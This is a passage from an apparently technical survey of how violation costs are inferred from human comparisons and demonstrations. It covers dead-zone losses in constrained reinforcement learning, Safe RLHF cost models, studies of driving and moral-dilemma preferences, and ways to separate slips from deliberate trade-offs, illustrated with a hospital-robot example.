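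The errors also measure only the boundary's location, not whether PBICRL recovered the penalties of −50 and −100. With 20 demonstrations per group instead of 100, the average error on the half-cheetah rose to 50.68. The spread across the five runs is about what we would expect if four runs fit well and one failed completely.

### When the average depends on a few terrible trips

If the rule limits the average number of wet cells per trip, ranking the trips correctly isn't enough. Suppose five trips cross 0, 1, 2, 3 and 24 wet cells, for an average of 6. A learner that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ranks them perfectly, but its scores average 2. If the limit is 5, these scores would wrongly show the robot complying.

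Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the Bradley–Terry model routinely underestimates average safety costs. Real costs are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few trajectories have very high costs. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to be in a bad position and hit another. But the fitted costs tend to be roughly symmetric. This is partly because, once the model scores the worst trajectory 5 units above the next one, it already gives the correct choice a probability above 99%, so widening the gap barely improves the fit.

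Preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL) learns from comparisons between trajectories and from a label marking each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Each label works as one more comparison, against an imaginary trajectory that sits exactly at the limit and has an estimated cost of 0. This also anchors the cost, but more weakly than "five extra steps" does, because it sets the boundary between safe and unsafe without expressing the cost in units of the task reward.

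The ordinary loss for an unsafe trajectory with estimated cost $\hat C$ is $-\log \text{sigmoid}(\hat C)$, which pushes the cost above 0. Li and colleagues change it to

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(\hat C - \delta),$$

which pushes the cost above $\delta$ instead. The interval from 0 to $\delta$ is the *dead zone*. At $\hat C = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the upward push grows from 0.50 to 0.73. A further term in the loss encourages the estimated costs to vary, which gives the policy a clearer signal to learn from. While the policy trains, the program also adjusts $\delta$ so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that the labels mark as unsafe.

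In six simulated robot tasks, the trained policies stayed within the true limit every time. Policies trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model exceeded it in five. The three navigation tasks, in which each collision costs 1, show the difference most clearly:

| | Goal | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Actual cost, dead zone | 18.5 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Actual cost, ordinary model | 27.0 | 41.9 | 50.8 |
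| Distance from true cost distribution, dead zone | 16.8 | 20.3 | 44.3 |
| Distance from true cost distribution, ordinary model | 42.7 | 36.5 | 78.8 |
| Accuracy, dead zone | 87% | 86% | 80% |
| Accuracy, ordinary model | 85% | 84% | 82% |

The safer policies earned slightly less reward, such as 23.4 instead of 24.3 on Goal.

The ordinary model may look worse here than it would with human answers. The comparisons came from a program that had access to the true costs and, in the main tests, always chose the safer trajectory. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from the percentage of answers favoring each trajectory, but here a difference of one collision and a difference of fifty both produced unanimous answers. When Li and colleagues made 10% of the labels on Goal wrong, the dead zone still gave the better distribution, with a distance of 36.8 against 60.1. With 30% wrong,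 the ordinary model was slightly better, at 79.6 against 82.8.

### Does the dead zone improve the order or only the size?

Li and colleagues prove that, if both losses start from the same point and use the same learning rate, the dead-zone loss gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost than the ordinary loss does at every later training step. They conclude that the dead-zone loss gives the learned distribution a heavier right tail.

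The proof follows the safety loss alone and treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number. With learning rate $\eta$, one update is

$$\hat C \;\leftarrow\; \hat C + \eta\,\big[1 - \text{sigmoid}(\hat C - \delta)\big].$$

This formula is the ordinary update with costs measured from $\delta$ instead of 0. This implies, though the theorem does not state it, that the dead zone never raises a cost by more than $\delta$ over what the ordinary loss would give. It also implies that long training raises every unsafe cost by nearly $\delta$ over that level, so a trip that barely exceeds the limit ends up with about the same increase as a disastrous one.

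The update also preserves the order of unsafe trajectories and brings their costs closer together. With $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, costs of 1 and 3 become 1.50 and 3.12, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.62. Under the ordinary loss, it shrinks only to 1.78. Any improvement in the order of the unsafe trajectories must come from the comparisons or from how the neural network links one trajectory's cost to another's.

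The experiments point the same way. As $\delta$ grew on the Goal task, the cost estimates changed far more than the accuracy:

| Dead zone $\delta$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Distance from true cost distribution | 38.9 | 33.5 | 16.8 | 29.1 |
| Actual cost (limit 20) | 28.1 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |

Li and colleagues don't define accuracy precisely, and its spread between runs is 2 or 3 points, so a gain of 4 points is modest. Accuracy was also highest at $\delta = 2$, where the distribution had become worse again. The dead zone mostly corrects the size of the costs, which a limit on the average cost depends on.

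The dead zone helps the hospital robot much less after the burst pipe, because both remaining routes are unsafe. It raises both costs by about the same amount, so it doesn't change the choice between them. The benchmarks couldn't have revealed a problem here, because a collision costs 1 whatever the robot hits, so no policy had to learn that one kind of violation is worse than another.

### Ranking harmful answers from a language model

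Developers of language models collect the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to earn a high reward. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and separately labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. When both answers were unsafe, the annotators still had to say which was worse.

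The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model*. Write $C_w$ and $C_l$ for the costs of the more and the less harmful answer, and let $s$ be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(C_w - C_l) \;-\; \log \text{sigmoid}(s_w C_w) \;-\; \log \text{sigmoid}(s_l C_l).$$

The last two terms compare each answer with an imaginary answer that has a cost of 0 and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. This fixed zero point is especially important here because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Without it, we could add 100 to the cost of every answer to one prompt without changing any of the rankings. Li and colleagues later applied the same idea to robots.

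The anchor sets a zero point for the costs but doesn't put them on the same scale as helpfulness. No annotator said how much helpfulness they would give up to avoid a given harm, which would be the equivalent of the 5-step delay. During training, a multiplier sets the exchange rate between cost and helpfulness, rising when the average cost is above the limit and falling when it is below. Like the hospital's multipliers, it doesn't measure how bad the harm is.

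After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. The rankings contributed to this drop, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier. But ranking answers by harm is harder than classifying them as safe or unsafe. The cost models classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly, but ranked only 70% to 76% of pairs correctly. The annotators agreed with one another on safety only about 67% of the time. More data of this kind has since become available, including *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which also keeps the two preferences separate.

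Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons between answers can outweigh the safety labels. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9 and another safe answer is slightly worse. When there are about twice as many comparisons as labels, as they say happens with five answers per prompt, the second answer's cost rises to 0.1, so it counts as unsafe.

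I don't think the example works against the loss above, because that loss includes a label for both answers in every comparison. The second answer therefore has as many label terms as ranking terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\text{sigmoid}(C_2) = \text{sigmoid}(C_1 - C_2)$, so $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$, and the answer is still classified as safe.

Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the original cost model classified only 94 as safe. A replacement that Pandit and colleagues trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the original model's sensitivity to alarming words. As they acknowledge, though, their labels don't capture degrees of harm. A classifier trained on them therefore hasn't learned which of several unsafe answers is worst.

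Most other successors have kept the comparisons and changed how the trained model uses the costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the average cost to stay below the limit with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates an answer. Li and colleagues tried their dead zone on the human rankings from Safe RLHF. The resulting model's answers beat the starting model's on harmlessness in 82% of comparisons, compared with 77% for ordinary Safe RLHF against the same starting model.

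Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to using average cost, because a low average can hide rare but severe harms. They start from a stricter condition, *stochastic dominance*, which requires that for every level of cost, the trained model be no more likely to exceed that level than the model it started from. Six of their seven variants gave safe answers 92% to 97% of the time and the seventh 88%, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. These rates were measured with the same cost model that guided the training.

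Strict dominance would suit costs that come from comparisons, because it depends only on their order. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change which distribution dominates, so it wouldn't matter if the cost model had scored the worst answers too low. But strict dominance is hard to train on directly, so Chittepu and colleagues replace it with a minimum total improvement, which adds up the differences in cost between the two models from the mildest answers to the worst. That sum depends on the size of the costs, and several of their variants give the worst answers the most weight. If Li and colleagues are right about heavy tails, ordinary comparisons underestimate the costs of those answers most.

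## What do people choose when every option breaks a rule?

Drivers often face small conflicts between rules. Passing a cyclist on a narrow road, for example, means either crossing the center line or leaving the cyclist too little room. Researchers have therefore used driving to test whether violation costs can predict what people choose.

### Comparing imperfect drives

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos of a car crossing the same scene and asked which drive in each pair was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

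A program then scored how badly each drive broke each of 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians and staying on the correct side of the road. The average drive broke four rules, and about 4% broke none. Helou and colleagues don't report how many pairs contain two rule-breaking drives, but if the compliant drives appear in pairs as often as the others, at least 92% of pairs do, or about 1,550. Many of these breaches were trivial, since crossing a lane line counted even where it was legal. Even when both drives in a pair broke a rule, a third drive through the same scene might have broken none.

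Experts had already ranked the 14 rules without seeing the answers. Their *rulebook* compares two drives by the highest-ranked rule each one breaks, and the drive whose rule ranks lower wins. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller breach wins. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it doesn't rank passing too close on the left against passing too close on the right. Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree for those pairs.

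They compared this rulebook with several models trained on the answers. The one closest to a penalty learner is logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight $w_i$ and multiplies it by the violation score $v_i$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\big[v_i(\tau_2) - v_i(\tau_1)\big]\Big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a penalty for each rule and no task reward. The table shows how often each method picked the drive that the crowd preferred, in scenes left out of the training data:

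| Method | All pairs | Votes split 60–40 or closer | Votes split wider than 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The median annotator agreed with the crowd on 84.1% of pairs, and all four methods came close to that. A method could score higher than 84.1%, because it has to predict the crowd's overall preference, which is steadier than any one member's opinion. Disagreement between people also can't explain the errors in the last column. The rulebook was wrong on 13% of the pairs where more than nine in ten annotators agreed, and these errors make up about a quarter of its mistakes.

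The regression weights are limited as violation costs. None of the 14 rules concerns delay, so we can use the weights to compare one breach with another but not to find how many minutes of delay a breach is worth. Helou and colleagues also trained the models only on which drive won, so a vote of 24 to 0 counted the same as one of 13 to 11. The regression's confidence still had a correlation of 0.66 with the annotators' agreement, which suggests that the regression recovered some information about the size of the differences.

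Two pairs of drives show an advantage and a drawback of ranking rules instead of giving violations numerical weights. In the first, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hits the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that drive higher, but logistic regression and the random forest both selected the drive that hits the pedestrian. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, so some answers about collisions may be unreliable. In the second pair, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side higher, but all 14 annotators preferred the drive that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher-ranked rule when it is below some threshold, which could be learned from the data.

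Later studies have collected other kinds of judgment. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations, trained raters score three trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, with legality as one of five criteria. Unlike a single vote, these scores can show how much worse one trajectory is than another. A small survey in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared people's choices with those of a script that puts safety first. Agreement was perfect in the first two of the seven scenes and weakest where the safety problem was less obvious or neither trajectory had one. In every scene, at least one of the two trajectories had no safety violation, so people never had to choose between two unsafe options.

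### Changing the ranking to suit the scene

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a different ranking on the Reasonable Crowd data. They sorted 19 rules into seven groups and ranked the groups instead of the individual rules. The dataset could test five of these groups, which they ranked in this order:

1. avoiding collisions and other immediate dangers;
2. staying on the correct part of the road;
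3. keeping a safe distance and similar habits;
4. behaving in ways that other road users can predict;
5. precautions against possible future dangers.

This ranking matched the crowd's answers on 80.9% of pairs, although Chang and colleagues had not fitted it to those answers. Tuning the numbers inside the rules, such as the distance that counts as too close, raised agreement to 81.8% on held-out data.

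Chang and colleagues then let the order of the lower four groups vary from scene to scene, while immediate dangers stayed at the top. Accuracy rose to 85.1% when only neighboring groups could swap and to 86.0% when any two could. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context.

The size of this gain is hard to interpret. Each scene has about 18 pairs on average, so a rise of five percentage points means getting about one more pair right per scene. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and choosing the best order for each scene would improve the score somewhat even if context made no difference. Chang and colleagues describe no held-out pairs for this test, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new drives.

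Chang and colleagues give one example that is more persuasive than the average. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the original ranking favors a sudden lane change to give them more room. Most annotators preferred the car to stay on course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, since the pedestrians closed the gap. If they are right, the violation cost of the same distance from a pedestrian depends on who caused it, and a program that measures only distance cannot account for the difference.

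How a program measures a breach also affects its accuracy. The original rule for staying on the correct side of the road applies to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's center point, the ranking gave a different choice on 69 pairs and accuracy fell by two points. An error in measuring the breach could be mistaken for an error in the violation cost.

### Choosing what to hit

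Driving simulators can force a choice in which every option does harm. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car that could change lanes but not brake. Obstacles blocked both lanes, except in some trials where one lane was empty. The driver had one or four seconds to choose. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups.

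The main model gives each obstacle a single value $v$, which we can read as the cost of hitting it. Leaving aside two small terms for a preferred lane and a reluctance to change lanes, the probability of driving into the left lane is

$$P(\text{left}) = \text{sigmoid}(v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{left}}).$$

A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man had 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy about 65% of the time. To test whether one value per obstacle was enough, Sütfeld and colleagues also fitted a model with a separate number for each of the 153 pairs of obstacles. That model could represent circular preferences, such as sparing a goat over a boar, a boar over a deer and a deer over a goat.

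| Accuracy on held-out choices | Parameters | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A model with one value per obstacle predicted new choices slightly better than a model with one number per pair of obstacles, which had too many parameters for 909 choices. A third model, with only five values for empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups, did almost as well as the first. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from easy comparisons, such as a person against an object. The evidence for any particular difference between two people is much weaker. For example, the fitted values imply that drivers would usually spare a man over a woman, but drivers hit the man in four of the five direct comparisons where they had four seconds to decide.

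Sütfeld and colleagues also excluded three people who went against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. That may be reasonable if they had misunderstood the task, but including them would lower the model's four-second accuracy by roughly one to three points.

The range of fitted values shrank by half when drivers had one second to choose. Noisier choices (a lower $\beta$) also shrink the fitted values, so this doesn't show that people cared half as much about what they hit. In trials with one obstacle and an empty lane, drivers with one second hit the obstacle 12.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for drivers with four seconds. The empty lane gives the values a zero point. Questions about delay or money could have given them a unit, but none were asked.

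### How many people make up for one?

Varying the number of people in each lane is another way to measure relative costs. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 4,000 choices by 189 people in a similar virtual car, with four seconds for each choice. When one adult stood in one lane and two or six in the other, only 7 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group. Twelve did when the larger group had four adults.

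They then moved the single adult onto a sidewalk, where driving is illegal in Germany. Suppose a driver would hit two people on the road rather than one on the sidewalk, but would mount the sidewalk to save three. If harm adds up from person to person, that driver considers hitting somebody on the sidewalk between two and three times as bad as hitting somebody on the road. Personal thresholds like this fit the drivers' choices very well, since changing 2.6% of the choices would have made every driver consistent with one.

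In the last test, the driver could save a group on the road by going over a cliff. In Faulhaber and colleagues' group model, the share of drivers choosing the cliff is assumed to rise with the size of the group and then level off. They report a switch point between four and five people, which is where the share levels off, not the number of strangers that a typical driver counts as equal to their own life. About half of the drivers consistently chose the cliff, even for the smallest group, so for them the test gives only an upper bound on the cost of sacrificing themselves.

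The *Moral Machine*, an online survey of similar dilemmas, collected more than 40 million judgments, according to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) write in *How does the method change what we measure?* that the survey's largest fitted weights favored people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Respondents' age and gender had small effects on most weights, but women favored female characters much more strongly than men did. Sütfeld and colleagues found weak evidence against this gender difference in their own experiment, whose participants were mostly undergraduates. A weight estimated from one group of people may therefore be wrong for another.

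A weight that predicts people's choices well can also be unsuitable for a machine to use. Age had the largest effect of any feature in the 2019 experiment, but a German government ethics commission ruled out using personal features such as age or gender in these decisions.

### Safety and progress in real traffic

The advantage of recorded traffic is that the drivers face real consequences. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, used drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at roundabouts and 288 at crosswalks. They scored each driver's options from −1 to 1 for safety and for progress, then compared two ways of combining the scores.

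*Weighted aggregation* multiplies each of the two scores by a weight and adds the results, so enough progress can make up for a loss of safety. *Satisficing* uses a safety threshold $\gamma$. An option's overall value is its safety score if that score is at or below $\gamma$, and its progress score otherwise.

In their example, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress, and waiting scores 0.5 and 0.1. If $w$ is the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on progress, waiting is the better choice when

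$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \;\ge\; -0.9w + (1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \ge 0.39.$$

A driver who waits could have any safety weight from 0.39 to 1, so this choice gives only a lower bound on the weight, as the porter's detours did.

Weighted aggregation could explain every recorded choice, but this is a very easy test, because we can usually explain why a driver went by putting all the weight on progress, or why a driver waited by putting it all on safety. Satisficing is harder to fit. When drivers were modeled as responding to what others do, it explained 68% of the choices at the intersection, 97% at roundabouts and all of them at crosswalks. When they were modeled as ignoring what others will do, it explained between 57% and 72%.

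The estimated safety weights clustered near the two extremes, and Sarkar and colleagues infer that drivers usually concentrate on either safety or progress. The estimated satisficing thresholds clustered near zero. Both patterns may result as much from how the estimates were chosen as from how people drive. When many weights fit, the procedure picks the one that gives the chosen action the highest score, which tends to be an extreme weight. In the example, it is a safety weight of 1. For the thresholds, Sarkar and colleagues plotted the middle of the range that fits. In the example, that range runs from −0.9 to 1, so its middle is 0.05.

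Predicting new choices is a better test. Sarkar and colleagues trained a regression tree to estimate each driver's weight or threshold from the car's speed, the maneuver and the type of scene. Its estimates predicted held-out choices better than equal weights did, under every theory of driver behaviour the study used. Weighted aggregation was more accurate at intersections and roundabouts, and satisficing at crosswalks. Perhaps drivers will give up a little safety to make progress among other cars but insist on a minimum level of safety around pedestrians. The crosswalk sample is small, though, and drivers in these recordings could usually wait, so few had to choose between two serious breaches.

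Both ways of combining the scores also assume that drivers choose sensibly given their preferences. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) reports that interacting drivers depart systematically from expected-utility choice, which could bias the inferred costs in one direction rather than just add noise.

### Would people do what they say?

People's judgments about a written moral dilemma can differ greatly from their choices in a simulation. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier experiment in which about 10% of people endorsed pushing when they read the dilemma, but up to 70% pushed in virtual reality.

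The 2019 study tested whether driving dilemmas have the same problem. Sütfeld and colleagues gave 85 people the same kinds of choices as text and as realistic scenes, either on a monitor or in a headset. A second experiment tested 93 more people under different time limits. Across all conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. Presentation had its clearest effect in the second experiment, where participants valued elderly people more when they saw a realistic scene.

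Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure very similar things. That is fair for the broad ranking, but less certain for the exact weights. The average weight for sparing a young person was 9.5, and using a headset could have changed it by between −2.3 and +4.4. Driving in a headset also differs from driving on a road. In two simulator studies cited in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, only about 43% of drivers chose to save the larger number, far fewer than in the experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues. Drivers in one of these simulator studies had only about two seconds to react.

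Another worry is that nobody gets hurt in a simulator. Some participants in Faulhaber and colleagues' experiment thought a car going 36 kilometers per hour was too slow to kill anyone, so one of them drove into the group instead of over the cliff. These people were comparing a likely injury with their own death, so we can't treat their choices as comparisons between lives. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) likewise found in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* that the perceived risk of injury changed how people programmed a car to choose between its driver and five pedestrians.

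Some evidence suggests that participants took the task seriously. A few people left the experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues because they didn't want to hit even virtual people. In the 2019 study, frequent video game players made much the same choices as everyone else, which they might not have done if they had treated the task as a game. But we can't tell from either result what people would do if the harm were real. People may also judge differently when they are at risk themselves. In a survey cited in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect the occupants.

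People can also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. In the Reasonable Crowd data, votes on 326 of the 1,682 pairs split 70–30 or closer. The 2017 virtual-reality study pooled everyone's answers because each person made only nine choices at each speed, too few to estimate personal values for 17 obstacles. The 2019 study estimated personal weights as well as the average. In its first experiment, the weight for sparing young people averaged 9.5, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between participants. The weight for sparing women averaged 3.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so participants agreed more closely about how much gender should count than about how much age should.

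Pooling could mislead the hospital robot in the same way. Suppose six porters in ten would always cross the wet floor and the other four would always go past the sleeping patients. At $\beta = 1$, a single set of costs fitted to all ten would make the two routes differ by only 0.4 steps, as if the porters hardly cared which route the robot took. Fitting costs to each porter separately would show their strong preferences, but the hospital would then have to decide whose costs the robot should use.

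## How can a deliberate trade-off be told from a mistake?

Suppose a porter usually keeps the robot out of the quiet ward, but steers it across on about one in twenty of the trips where the shortcut saves 6 steps. If the porter never made mistakes, a single crossing would show that a quiet cell costs at most 6 steps. If the crossings are wrong turns, they put no upper limit on the cost. We can't tell from the crossing rate alone whether the crossings are deliberate or mistakes.

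### One crossing in twenty

With only the shortcut and the clear route open, the noisy-choice model reduces to

$$P(\text{cross}) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(g - w)\big),$$

where $g$ is the number of steps the shortcut saves and $w$ is the violation cost of the quiet cell. Any pair of $\beta$ and $w$ for which $\beta(6 - w) = -3$ predicts a rate of 4.7%:

| Explanation | Saves 0 steps | Saves 6 steps | Saves 11 steps |
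|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$, cost 12 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| $\beta = 1$, cost 9 | 0.01% | 4.7% | 88% |
| $\beta = 2$, cost 7.5 | under 0.001% | 4.7% | 99.9% |
| Constant slip rate, unlimited cost | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A million more trips with a saving of 6 would only make the 4.7% estimate more precise, but a few trips with a different saving would help tell the rows apart. Out of twenty trips with a saving of 11, we should see about 8, 18, 20 or 1 crossings, depending on which row is true. The log-odds of crossing are $\beta(g - w)$, a straight line in the saving $g$ that has slope $\beta$ and reaches zero where $g$ equals the cost $w$, so we need trips with two different savings to find both $\beta$ and $w$.

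The second point can involve little or no temptation. In 200 trips where the shortcut saves nothing, a porter with a constant slip rate would cross nine or ten times, while the other three porters would probably not cross at all. The hospital could therefore measure the slip rate without giving anybody a reason to disturb the patients.

A constant rate doesn't prove that the cost is unlimited, though. A porter who slips on 4.7% of trips and puts the cost at 20 steps would match the last row almost exactly, because a saving of 11 steps is still far too small to tempt them.

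Comparison questions have the same ambiguity, since the answers to any one question determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a nearly even split in the answers can therefore mean that two options are about equally good, or that people have trouble seeing an important difference between them. The second possibility matters when the harm from breaking a rule is easy to miss, as when noise wakes a patient behind a closed door.

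### What each misreading does

A learner that treats a slip as a choice underestimates the cost of breaking the rule. Suppose the porter puts the cost of a quiet cell at 30 steps but enters the ward by mistake on 4.7% of trips. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ and no slips infers a cost of 9. If the clear route then closes, the wet route has a total cost of 21 steps, including 5 for each of its three wet cells. The learner estimates the quiet route's total cost at 17, so the robot goes past the sleeping patients, although the porter would have put that route at 38.

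Treating a deliberate violation as a mistake makes the rule look absolute. Suppose the cost of crossing the ward really is 9 and the porter intended every crossing. A learner that discards the crossings as errors is left with a log of perfect compliance, which sets no upper limit on the cost. The robot then goes through the three wet cells when the porter would have crossed the ward. If building work lengthens the clear route to 60 steps, the robot still takes that route, even when carrying urgent medicine.

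Neither error is a safe default, because overestimating the cost of breaking one rule makes a learner too ready to break another. The first error at least has a warning sign. If a learner with $\beta = 1$ treats a constant slip rate of 4.7% as deliberate, its estimated cost is always 3 more than the number of steps the shortcut saves. It infers a cost of 9 where the shortcut saves 6 steps, 14 where it saves 11 and 23 where it saves 20. An estimate that rises by one for every step added to the detour probably doesn't reflect a real cost.

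### Setting the noise level

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to let $\beta$ account for all of them. Liu and colleagues list this as an advantage of the maximum-entropy framework common in inverse constraint learning, since it represents imperfect behaviour without describing any particular mistake. But the value of $\beta$ is difficult to choose, and many methods leave it at 1.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate $\beta$ beforehand from tasks whose reward they already know. In the hospital, we could give the porter a choice between two routes, of 10 and 12 steps, that break no rules. If the porter picks the shorter one 88% of the time, then $\text{sigmoid}(2\beta) = 0.88$ and $\beta$ is about 1. The crossing rate of 4.7% then gives a cost of 9 steps.

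In the simulated grids, 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards were enough to calibrate $\beta$. When the simulated person was very noisy, learning with the fitted $\beta$ worked about as well as learning with the true one, and much better than with $\beta = 1$. Fitting $\beta$ also helped when the mistakes were systematic rather than random. It helped in a study with real people too.

Ghosal and colleagues found that setting $\beta$ too high does more damage than setting it too low, so they recommend erring on the low side. A high $\beta$ implies that mistakes are almost impossible, so the learner has to explain a mistake by changing its estimate of the reward. If the true cost is 20 steps, a crossing that saves 6 steps has a probability of about one in 1,100 at $\beta = 0.5$, but one in 1.4 trillion at $\beta = 2$. After one such crossing, a learner using the higher value will cut its estimate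 of the cost drastically. For a rule the porter seldom breaks, a lower $\beta$ means a higher estimated cost. This is cautious when there is only one rule, but when two rules conflict, it favors one over the other.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner with the wrong $\beta$ still ranks policies correctly in the environment where it watched the demonstrator. In the earlier example, the porter made 80 of 100 trips on the clear route, 15 on the wet route and 5 on the quiet route. At any $\beta$, the learner ranks the wet route above the quiet one because the porter used it more often. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a changed floor plan. If the clear route closes and the wet route becomes one step longer, $\beta = 0.5$ gives totals of 14.3 steps for the wet route and 15.5 for the quiet one, so the robot crosses the water. With $\beta = 2$, the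 totals are 11.8 and 11.4, so it takes the quiet route past the patients.

The same paper proves that the ranking is not robust to any other error in the noisy-choice model, and a constant slip rate is such an error. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted $\beta$ beats a default one, which is compatible with the fitted one sometimes giving the wrong ranking.

Using a single $\beta$ also means assuming the demonstrator is equally careful about everything. Xing gives an example in which people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Options A, B and C are ordered from best to worst, and 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is correct in every comparison, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Porters might produce the same pattern if they notice water easily but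 often forget the patients.

### Letting single actions be mistakes

A mixture model keeps slips separate from choices. Suppose that on a share $s$ of trips the porter isn't paying attention and takes one of the two routes at random:

$$P(\text{cross}) = (1-s)\,\text{sigmoid}\big(\beta(g-w)\big) + \frac{s}{2}.$$

With $s = 2\%$, $\beta = 1$ and a cost of 9, the probability that a crossing was a slip is 92% if it saved 2 steps, 18% if it saved 6 and 1% if it saved 11. This works without labels showing which trips were mistakes, but the savings have to vary. If every shortcut saves 6 steps, a cost of 9 with no inattention fits the log exactly as well as an unlimited cost with 9.5% inattention.

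Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give each action its own reliability between 0 and 1. This works like a separate $\beta$ for each action, so an action with reliability 0 counts as random and has no effect on the learned reward. Under their prior, most reliabilities are likely to be close to 1, but a few can be near 0. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reward and identifying the actions that don't fit it. On simulated data and real vehicle routes, it recovered rewards more accurately than earlier methods.

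The method has a serious drawback for learning violation costs because it treats both mistakes and deliberate breaches as noise. This noise includes new taxi drivers who don't know the roads and dishonest ones who take a detour on purpose to charge more. Ignoring both makes sense if we only want to know how an honest, experienced driver values each road. But if 5 of 100 trips deliberately cross the ward, the algorithm could discard them because they are rare and don't fit the other 95. Those five trips are the only evidence that the violation cost has an upper limit.

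Some mistakes are only a few centimeters. If the porter aims to keep the robot one meter from the beds, an unsteady hand will put it at 0.95 meters on one trip and 1.05 on the next. Rickenbach and colleagues tolerate such errors by using penalties in place of strict optimality conditions. On three simulated systems with noisy demonstrations, their method estimated the objective better than the usual ways of relaxing the conditions. It does not determine whether the porter meant to go closer than one meter.

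### False beliefs and temptation

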